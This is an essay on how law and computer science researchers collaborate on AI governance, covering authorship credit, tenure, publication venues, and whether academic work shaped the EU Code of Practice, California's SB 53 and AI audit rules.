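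Most of these rules don't apply at a policy outlet. Lawfare's research paper series published *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) when Curl, the first author, was a third-year student at Harvard Law School. He had first worked with Kapoor and Narayanan, both computer scientists, while studying computer science at Princeton. The three would have found it hard to publish on equal terms in a traditional venue, because a law review might have treated Curl as a student and a conference might have asked for a new technical result.

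### Single authors, pairs and long lists

A 2014 study by Christopher Cotropia and Lee Petherbridge found that about 86% of more than 19,000 law review articles published between 1990 and 2010 had a single author. They took a random half of the articles in the top 100 law reviews. Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, cites the figure in *Why law professors should co-author academic articles with law students* as evidence that legal academia discourages collaboration. He says that legal scholars respect the single-author article most.

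Andrew Hayashi, a law professor at the University of Virginia, covered a longer period in *The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars* (2022). In his data, also from 100 leading law reviews, the single-author share fell from 94% in the 1980s to 86% in the 2010s. By 2019, more than 15% of articles had at least two authors. But Hayashi counted only people who had published more than one article in these journals. If a law professor wrote with a computer scientist who published in them only once, the article apparently counted as single-authored. The 86% may therefore include some joint work relevant to AI governance.

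Machine learning has no tradition of working alone. The programme of ICML's *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* (2025) lists 27 papers, all with more than one author. The median number of authors is four, and the maximum is 34.

Legal scholars collaborate more when they need skills they don't have. Ginsburg and Miles (2011), in *Empiricism and the Rising Incidence of Coauthorship in Law*, studied articles in the top 15 law reviews from 2000 to 2010. They found that the growth of empirical research, which analyses data, accounted for a substantial share of the growth in co-authorship. They also described a common rule of thumb for sharing the credit. If a paper is worth Q and has n authors, each of them gets:

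Q / n

If credit is split equally, each of the workshop paper's 34 authors gets about 3%. A promotion committee is unlikely to calculate credit this way, but a law professor used to writing alone may well wonder what each author contributed.

Partners from different fields also find it hard to judge each other's effort. Ginsburg and Miles imagine a physicist who can't tell whether a poet co-author dashed off a few lines or worked on them for weeks. A lawyer has the same trouble judging code, as does a programmer judging a page of case law. One remedy Ginsburg and Miles suggest is to keep working with the same person, so that unequal contributions even out over several papers. Cooper has worked repeatedly with both Grimmelmann and Lemley.

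Author order can also mislead people. Alphabetical order is the norm in law, although Ginsburg and Miles found some evidence that it is less common in empirical papers. They suggest that people with valuable technical skills may bargain for first place. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. Daniel Ho, the law professor who directs Stanford's RegLab, was last of ten authors on a paper at the 2025 workshop. A computer scientist would probably assume he was the senior researcher, while a colleague in law might think he had contributed least.

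Villasenor says that hiring and promotion put strong pressure on law professors not to write with ordinary law students, while engineering professors are expected to publish with theirs. Law also has few research students. In autumn 2021, roughly six of the 1,400 or so students at UCLA's law school were studying for its research doctorate, while the university's engineering school had about 1,100 PhD students. A computer scientist can therefore give a doctoral student several months of experiments to run for a joint paper, while the law professor may have to do all the legal research or pay an assistant who isn't credited as an author.

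Villasenor also cites Cotropia and Petherbridge's finding that team-written law review articles receive more citations than single-author ones. This doesn't prove that working together makes an article better. Well-known scholars may find partners more easily, and each additional author, along with their colleagues, may cite the article in later papers.

### Careers and joint appointments

The most detailed evidence on careers comes from *Bridging the Computer Science-Law Divide* (Bestavros, Dogan and colleagues, 2022), a report by researchers at Georgetown and Boston University. They held a four-hour video workshop with 35 experts in April 2020, then interviewed participants and others whom the participants recommended.

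Most respondents described joint research as a labour of love that earned little credit towards tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse junior professors. They advised junior researchers to keep to one main field until they have tenure. For legal scholars, that means writing what looks like a traditional law review article, and for computer scientists, it means having enough technical work to justify tenure without counting the legal part. Joint work can be "an extra feather in the cap", but junior researchers have to do it in addition to their other work or wait until they have tenure.

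An AI governance researcher who postpones a study of a new law for five years will probably be too late to influence how anyone applies it, and the models will have changed by then.

A senior computer scientist told Bestavros and colleagues that collaborations are often lopsided, because it is hard to do original work in both fields at once. One partner may mainly inform the other. For example, a computer scientist may check the technical parts of a legal article, or a lawyer may explain a privacy rule that a new algorithm has to satisfy. The work can still be good, but the partner who only supplies information gains little that their own department will reward. Bestavros and colleagues suggest that established researchers start with a policy paper or commentary, which is useful and can lead to a more ambitious project.

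A joint appointment can make things worse for a junior professor, because both departments may apply their usual tenure standards and expect committee work. One respondent called having twice as many committees "inhuman". Job titles also differ, because a new law professor often starts as an associate professor and a new computer scientist as an assistant professor.

Northwestern University has tried to reduce the risk with a single tenure process:

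1. The candidate's home department forms the committee and collects letters from outside experts.
2. The other department reviews the file and votes first.
3. If it votes no, the home department can still give the candidate tenure, but has to take on the whole appointment.

This protects the candidate from losing everything if one department objects. It also gives them a strong reason to write mainly for the home department, whose publishing habits guide the committee. At Northeastern University, someone from the second department sits on the committee, and that department's chair or dean adds a written opinion.

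Bestavros and colleagues think the safest option for most people without tenure is probably a courtesy appointment like Ho's in computer science at Stanford, as long as it brings no duties in the second department. A computer scientist who wants a main post in a law school will find it harder, because many law schools don't hire professors without a law degree.

The participants were mostly people who had succeeded, so the report has little from those who gave up on joint work or left for a company or a non-profit. The report was intended to encourage such work, and it states that its inquiry was not comprehensive. The workshop also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Universities have since become much keener on AI, but they may not have changed how they award tenure.

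Attitudes to co-authorship seem to have improved. Ginsburg and Miles cite a 1987 article that told young legal scholars not to co-author, because it takes longer and they would have to share the credit. Credit Slips' *Co Authoring in Legal Academia* (2022) recalls a rumour that some law schools once discounted joint work or refused to count it, and says things have changed. That is only hearsay, but it fits Hayashi's numbers. A law professor who writes with another law professor now probably faces little suspicion. But when a law professor writes a conference paper with a computer scientist, the law school has to judge an unfamiliar kind of publication as well as an unfamiliar co-author.

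### Notes, random order and split projects

Teams have found several ways to share credit without waiting for universities to change. The simplest is a note in the paper saying that two people contributed equally, but readers who see only a citation miss it. Reuel and Bucknall jointly led the 2024 catalogue of open problems, but citing it as "Reuel et al." leaves out Bucknall's name. According to Hayashi, many law journals have recently begun to print all the authors' names in the first citation, which partly solves the problem in law.

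Other teams list the names in random order and say so in a footnote. This stops people whose names begin with A from always coming first and makes clear that the order doesn't reflect contribution. But a computer science committee may still look for a first author and miss the footnote. A note on who contributed most, like the one in the unlearning paper led by Barez, is more useful, especially on a long list.

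A more ambitious solution is to split one project into two publications, as Cooper and Lemley did with their research on books inside language models. Cooper, the computer scientist, is first author of the paper with the measurements, and Lemley, the law professor, is first author of the legal article, although alphabetical order would have put Cooper first on both. Each therefore leads a publication that colleagues in their own field can judge.

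Splitting a project into two papers also avoids the rules against simultaneous submission. A team can't send one manuscript to a conference and thirty law reviews at the same time, but it can send an experiment to the conference and a legal argument to the law reviews. The legal article can then be as long as it needs to be, and the technical paper can leave out most of the case law.

Splitting joint work requires a second paper, and not everyone can find a partner willing to write it. Lemley had more co-authors than any other legal scholar in Hayashi's data in both the 2000s and the 2010s. He had 26 in the 2010s, when the average among those who co-authored at all was 2.2. Bestavros and colleagues also mention that he has repeatedly hired postdoctoral researchers to work on computer science and law. His example shows that a split can work for an established professor with many contacts,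 but a junior researcher would find it much harder to do the same.

Splitting review between fields may also lower quality, because reviewers may never check how the two halves connect. Technical reviewers can judge whether a model reproduced a passage, and legal editors can check what a court said about copies, but neither group is well placed to judge whether the measured probability is the right evidence for the legal conclusion.

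### The Computer Science and Law Symposium

That connection is the main concern of the Symposium on Computer Science and Law, which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has held since 2019. The organisers treat the "and" in its name as a logical operator, so a paper must belong to both fields. Their 2026 call for papers asks for rigorous technical reasoning and rigorous legal analysis of a problem that interests both fields. The paper must also engage with the literature of both fields and combine the two in a way that achieves more than either could alone.

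Feigenbaum and Weitzner explain that combining legal and technical work can itself be new research. A paper might show for the first time whether the existing answers to a legal question and a technical question are compatible. It might not be original enough for a law review or a computer science conference, but it would still qualify for the symposium.

One example concerns police software for investigating crimes on file-sharing networks. The police want to keep the software secret, but a defendant has a right to challenge the evidence it produces. A team of computer scientists and a law professor proposed using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The police could then answer a defence expert's questions about the software without handing it over. A cryptographer working alone might not have known which questions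 the defence is entitled to ask, and a lawyer might have assumed that secrecy and a fair trial were incompatible here.

The rule excludes some good research. A law professor's analysis of an AI statute belongs in a law journal, and a better method for searching court records belongs at a computing conference. Feigenbaum and Weitzner stress that they are not criticising such work, which already has good venues. The rule also excludes some technical AI governance research from the symposium, such as a new way to detect training from a chip's power use, which could be valuable to a regulator without containing any legal analysis.

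The symposium is archival, meaning that acceptance counts as formal publication, and researchers can cite its proceedings by page number. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann published a 16-page "short version" of their article on the generative AI supply chain at the symposium in 2024, and the full article is dated 2025.

### Workshops and position papers

Researchers whose work is mainly technical can present it at the ICML workshops on technical AI governance. The eight organisers of the first workshop, in July 2025, included Reuel, Bucknall and Trager, who had worked on the catalogue of open problems, and Barez and Osborne of Oxford's AIGI. The Cambridge group behind attestable audits and the team that tested watermarks in four media both presented there. The programme doesn't include the number of papers the organisers rejected, so a promotion committee can't use it to judge how selective the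 workshop was.

The second workshop took place on 10 July 2026, according to ICML. In ICML's *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, the organisers wrote that the field "lacks a consistent, dedicated venue". Their own workshop isn't guaranteed to continue, because organisers have to apply again each year. For 2026 the conference received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44 (about 18%). Neu and Paquette, in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, explain that they made the selection without outside reviewers. They first reduced the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops, and then had to make some subjective decisions. They decided case by case whether to invite the organisers of an earlier workshop back.

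Those figures are acceptance rates for workshop proposals, not for the papers submitted to a workshop. A researcher who quoted the 18% on a CV as a paper acceptance rate would be misleading the committee.

Workshops at machine learning conferences are usually non-archival, so acceptance doesn't count as formal publication. Regulatable ML's *Call for Papers* states that its 2025 workshop is non-archival. STAIG, an AI governance workshop at a 2025 human-computer interaction conference, has the same policy. AIGOV, another governance workshop, lets authors choose whether their papers are archival.

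Non-archival workshops are useful to a joint team because they are quick and don't stop anyone from publishing the work elsewhere later. Regulatable ML planned to announce its decisions 24 days after the deadline, and AIGOV planned to take 14. STAIG asked for no more than four pages. The call for papers for a governance workshop in December 2025 welcomed work that other venues had already published. A workshop paper adds little to a tenure file, but a team can get comments from machine learning researchers in the summer, improve the paper and send it to law reviews the following February.

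Position papers are an archival alternative. Since 2024, ICML has had a separate track for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. Wallach and colleagues used this format for their argument about measurement. The track suits a policy researcher who has a good argument about machine learning but no new algorithm. It is less useful to a law professor, whose colleagues may not know that a short conference paper can be a serious publication.

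### Do the new venues solve the credit problem?

Workshop papers already benefit some researchers. MIRI's technical governance team had six papers at the 2026 workshop. Its members work for a non-profit, so they don't need a law school or a computer science department to count those papers towards tenure. Neither does a doctoral student looking for a policy job or a professor who already has tenure. Professors who still need tenure benefit least, although they are the people who could make joint research a normal academic career.

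In their 2025 advice to tenure committees, Feigenbaum and Weitzner recommend pointing out that many candidates will also have published in at least one leading venue in law or computer science. This is sensible advice for winning a tenure case, but it suggests that symposium papers are not yet enough by themselves. A junior author whose paper was accepted because it combines two fields may still need another paper in just one of them.

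Tenure committees also ask outside experts for letters about a candidate's work. In a small field, the people who understand that work best have often written papers or organised workshops with the candidate. Coupette and Hartung say that truly anonymous review is hardly possible in their own small community, and that avoiding reviewers with ties to the authors will get harder as more people work together. Feigenbaum and Weitzner answer that senior people in computer science and law have experience writing such letters, and that experts from neighbouring fields can write them too. Their answer is fair for candidates whose work has a strong technical or legal part, but weaker for those whose main contribution is combining the fields.

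Funding is another difficulty, especially in computer science, where departments expect professors to win grants for their research and students. Bestavros and colleagues reported in 2022 that funding agencies rarely supported joint work with law. In 2025, Feigenbaum and Weitzner warned that researchers could no longer count on winning US federal grants with a reasonable amount of effort. They hope companies will pay for more of the research, which would make universities more dependent on the industry whose products they study.

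Some universities have tried to avoid the old departments. Boston University has created a faculty of computing and data sciences, and Berkeley a division of computing, data science and society, partly so that they can hire and promote people who don't fit the usual categories. One respondent told Bestavros and colleagues that this is better than changing an existing department, because a new one can set its own norms. But other departments may see the new faculty's professors as lower in rank, and those professors may struggle to move to a university without a similar faculty.

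The new venues have made joint work easier to publish, but only a hiring department can decide whether it counts. Bestavros and colleagues recommend that law schools promise in the appointment letter to count peer-reviewed work on law and policy towards tenure. A computer science department could make the same promise about symposium papers. The best time for a candidate to ask is before accepting the job, when the department still has a reason to agree.

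## Has university research changed laws or official practice?

University researchers have helped to write rules on AI, but it is much harder to show that a rule would have been different without them. "Influence" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

- **Citation.** An official document refers to the research. The document itself proves this, though officials may have found the paper after making up their minds.
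- **Consultation.** Officials ask researchers for advice. Appointments and lists of participants prove that they asked, but not that they listened.
- **Text.** A researcher's wording or method ends up in a rule. To prove this, someone has to compare drafts and rule out other sources.
- **A changed decision.** Officials do something they would not otherwise have done. The best evidence would be a plan that they abandoned for the reasons the research gave.

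### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The clearest case of academics writing official text is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the code on marking AI-generated content. The AI Act states model providers' duties broadly, and the Code describes in more detail how to meet them.

The European Commission says its AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists who led each one. Nuria Oliver of the ELLIS Alicante Foundation and the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila, led technical risk mitigation, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led internal risk management, and Matthias Samwald led risk assessment. Digital Watch's *Academics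 to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three influential members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing and the leaders' international expertise.

The chairs signed the first draft of the Code in November 2024 and asked for comments. The European Commission reports that they received 354 written submissions and held workshops with the companies that make the models. About 1,000 stakeholders took part in all. After two more drafts, the chairs finished the Code in July 2025. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then approved it.

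The final Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety and security chapter as the most detailed set of rules for AI models in any jurisdiction studied. The chapter lists systemic risks, from major accidents to loss of control, and commits companies not to proceed in some circumstances. It also includes human uplift testing, which measures how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. Schwab and colleagues found that method in only one other document, the UK AI Security Institute's description of its own approach.

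A research method has therefore reached an official text that academics drafted, but it is harder to say who put it there. Because the process had 1,000 participants, any given sentence may have come from a company, a campaign group or a government, and the chairs may only have edited it.

The Code is also voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out that a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how, which may take more work. Signing doesn't give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the Act. Only formal European standards do that, and none exists yet for these models. Schwab and colleagues report that the recent amendments to the Act removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU, on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect".

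The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules on AI models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now ask for technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It made its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

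Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but it may not be able to do so often. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

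These requests changed official practice. But the duty to publish a summary of training data comes from the Act, which politicians had agreed before the chairs started work. The academics had much more influence on how companies can comply than on whether they must.

### The California report and SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, and asked three academic leaders for advice. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June 2025. Fourteen of its 23 authors were at Stanford, including Percy Liang, Daniel Ho and Anka Reuel. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

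The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law "builds on" the report. The three leaders were more careful, and said only that it "moves us towards" the report's principles. A comparison of the two texts supports the more careful version:

| Subject | The report | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
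| Safety practices | Developers should publish their risks and safeguards | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Outside assessment | Essential, because developers can't fully understand the risks alone | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but don't have to use any |
| Independent researchers | A safe harbour for testing in good faith | No safe harbour |
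| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of risks that break no law, and whether to include contractors | Protects reports of catastrophic danger, but only from employees who work on such risks |
| Incidents | Developers must report, users may report | Developers must report within 15 days, and the public may report |
| Who is covered | Be wary of tests based on a developer's general characteristics, and keep thresholds easy to change | A revenue test, which only the legislature can change |

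The bill matches the report most closely on incident reporting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes the report's recommendation to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and says that recent amendments adopt it. The state's emergency services office must read developers' reports but can choose whether to read the public's. Some of the report's authors had already helped write a similar recommendation for a federal advisory committee, and they brought the idea to California.

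The report also advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines. SB 53 accordingly excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. The advice seems to have had more influence on how the bill defines risk than on the evidence the committee cites. The committee illustrates the biological risk with a classroom exercise at MIT, in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. A claim about marginal risk needs a comparison with students who had only a search engine, and the committee's account doesn't include one.

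Other parts of SB 53 predate the report. SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections, outside audits and a public computing cluster for researchers, so Bommasani and colleagues could have supported these ideas but not originated them.

The audit clause is the best evidence of where their influence ended. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols and send a summary to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says this fitted the report's emphasis on independent evaluation. But legislators deleted the clause, along with protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says they did this to address opponents'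 concerns.

Supporters and opponents of the bill both quoted the academics' report. Anthropic supported the bill because it put the report's principle of "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. Three business groups opposed the bill unless it was amended, and quoted the report's warning that small companies such as DeepSeek can build risky models, which a revenue test would miss. The groups had read the report correctly, but the legislature kept the revenue test.

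The governor vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, commissioned a study, and signed SB 53 three months after receiving the report. This sequence suggests that the report influenced his decision, but he might have signed SB 53 anyway because it was far weaker. SB 1047 would have created a new state board and fined developers up to 10% of a model's training cost for a first offence. My guess is that the report made it easier for him to sign SB 53 and improved some of the bill's details.

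### The Copyright Office

The US Copyright Office drew on research into memorization for its 2025 report on generative AI training. The Office took the view that anything a model's weights contain is a fixed copy, which is close to what Cooper and Grimmelmann had argued in an article the year before. Their article may not have persuaded the Office, since its lawyers could have reached the same conclusion from the statutory definition of a copy.

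The effect on the law is smaller still. The Office advises Congress, judges can disagree with it, and even Cooper has since argued, with Lemley, for a narrower test. Citation counts would measure influence poorly here, because lawyers cite Carlini's privacy papers for opposite conclusions and every citation would count equally.

### Academics inside government

Researchers can have more influence by joining or advising an authority than by writing to it. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a new Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities. The Act also allows the panel to issue formal alerts about models that may pose a systemic risk, even models below the compute threshold.

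The Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, the verification specialist in AIGI's technical programme at Oxford. His appointment gives the people who enforce the Act an adviser with relevant technical knowledge, but it could also create conflicts of interest. AIGI's researchers develop methods for checking AI models, and Abate may have to judge whether a company's method is better than one from his own university. Some companies will also suspect that the concerns of the programme's American funder have influenced the regulator.

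Stanford's position in California was similar. Li co-led the report while co-directing HAI, whose founding corporate members include Google, a developer of the kind of model SB 53 covers. The report states that its authors acted independently of their institutions, and it called for outside assessment, which a developer would have been unlikely to request. But it also relied on Stanford's own Foundation Model Transparency Index to show that developers disclose too little. The index was probably the best evidence available, but Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, had helped create it.

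The UK AI Security Institute has a different conflict of interest. It employs researchers who publish with universities, including on several of the open-problems papers, but it has no statutory powers and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. A researcher who leaves a university for the institute gains access to unreleased models, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that develop them. A law giving the institute a right of access would remove much of that pressure.

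The same few people also advise several governments. Bengio chaired a working group for the EU Code, reviewed the draft of the California report, and led the International AI Safety Report, which the California committee cites repeatedly. Agreement between these documents is therefore weaker evidence of scientific consensus than it looks. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave few people who understand the subject. Authorities would do better to publish each adviser's funding and keep advisers out of decisions about their own methods and sponsors.

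### What twenty jurisdictions ask for

Schwab and colleagues show the extent of official demand for evaluation methods. They worked for a taskforce at Arcadia Impact and for The Future Society, both non-profits, and read AI rules in twenty "middle powers", influential jurisdictions without a developer of frontier models. The sample includes the EU, the UK, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, but not the United States or China.

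They found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. The details are less impressive:

| Feature | Provisions |
|---|---|
| In binding law | 6 |
| In binding law, and requiring the model's developer to evaluate it | 2 |
| Mention self-assessment | 90 |
| Allow for an independent third party | 30 |
| Name safety testing, the most common method | 21 |
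| Name tests of whether people can stop or override the AI | 4 |
| Name human uplift testing | 2 |

The two binding duties on developers are in the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law, although the paper's abstract mentions only the EU. Schwab and colleagues say that the great majority of provisions name a method without specifying a threshold, a benchmark or a failure condition. A company told to carry out "safety testing" can therefore choose an easy test and decide for itself what result is good enough. The paper gives no exact count of the provisions that do say what an evaluator must examine and what counts as failing.

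Schwab and colleagues recorded each section of a document separately, so a long guidance note can count for more than a short statute. Thirteen of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions come from New South Wales. The paper is a working draft and covers the texts but not how people apply them. A Japanese expert told the team that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, counting only binding law underestimates how much companies have to do.

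Eleven of the jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. This arrangement helps researchers, who get jobs and access to models, more than it helps people who want unsafe models changed.

### Do adequate audit methods exist?

Several governments now want independent auditors as well. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, and the data protection commissioner of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own laws, runs a certification scheme. The six American companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 will also need auditors or evaluators if they keep their pledge. These measures won't help much unless the auditors have methods that work, and whether they do depends on what they are asked to check.

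Auditors can already check whether a company followed its own procedures, much as financial auditors do. California's abandoned clause would have required this kind of audit, so a lack of technical methods was not a good reason to delete it. However, a company with an undemanding protocol can easily pass such an audit.

Checking what a model can do is harder, since tests are much better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. No dependable method exists for confirming that a model has no hidden objective, as Seth and Sankarapu argued. An accreditation scheme that calls all three tasks "audits" would encourage customers to trust the last as much as the first.

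Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Schwab and colleagues found that governments have mostly borrowed these standards from data protection and financial supervision. The UAE's central bank, for instance, wants qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. Such reviews are sensible, but they reveal little about whether the AI gives customers correct answers.

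### The sceptical case

A sceptic would say that politicians decide what they want and then look for professors to support it. No new research finding decided the outcome in California, Chile or Canada. California's legislators kept the recommendations that companies could accept and dropped the audits. Chile's government proposed a bill modelled on the EU's, and academics, businesses and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that the bill had stalled and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it. An expert on Canada said the country was reluctant to pass a general AI law because it prioritised commercial development.

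The sceptic can add that legislators keep requiring tools that don't exist. They required robust watermarks before anyone could make them for text, and they now require evaluations without saying what a good one is. Research published after a law passes can only help companies interpret it, and by then the companies' own lawyers and engineers are already doing that.

I think university research has mostly influenced the details of law and official practice rather than the big decisions. No university paper led the EU to regulate AI or California to keep its audits. Researchers have more influence over how to count compute, what an incident report should contain or which test shows that a model makes a weapon easier to build, because politicians seldom have strong views on such questions. For example, the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines now distinguish isolating a record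 from singling out a person, as Cohen and Nissim proposed in 2019. Such a distinction can determine whether a company's data are subject to the law.

Legal duties can help close the gap between rules and tools by giving funders and companies a reason to pay for methods they might otherwise neglect, and the Commission has promised to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. But companies have to comply in the meantime, and the habits they form could be hard to change. If the AI Office accepts weak evaluations in its first year because nothing better is available, a company can later argue that the same evidence was good enough before. Researchers who want to influence official practice may therefore achieve more by giving the AI Office a usable test now than by publishing a much better one in 2029.
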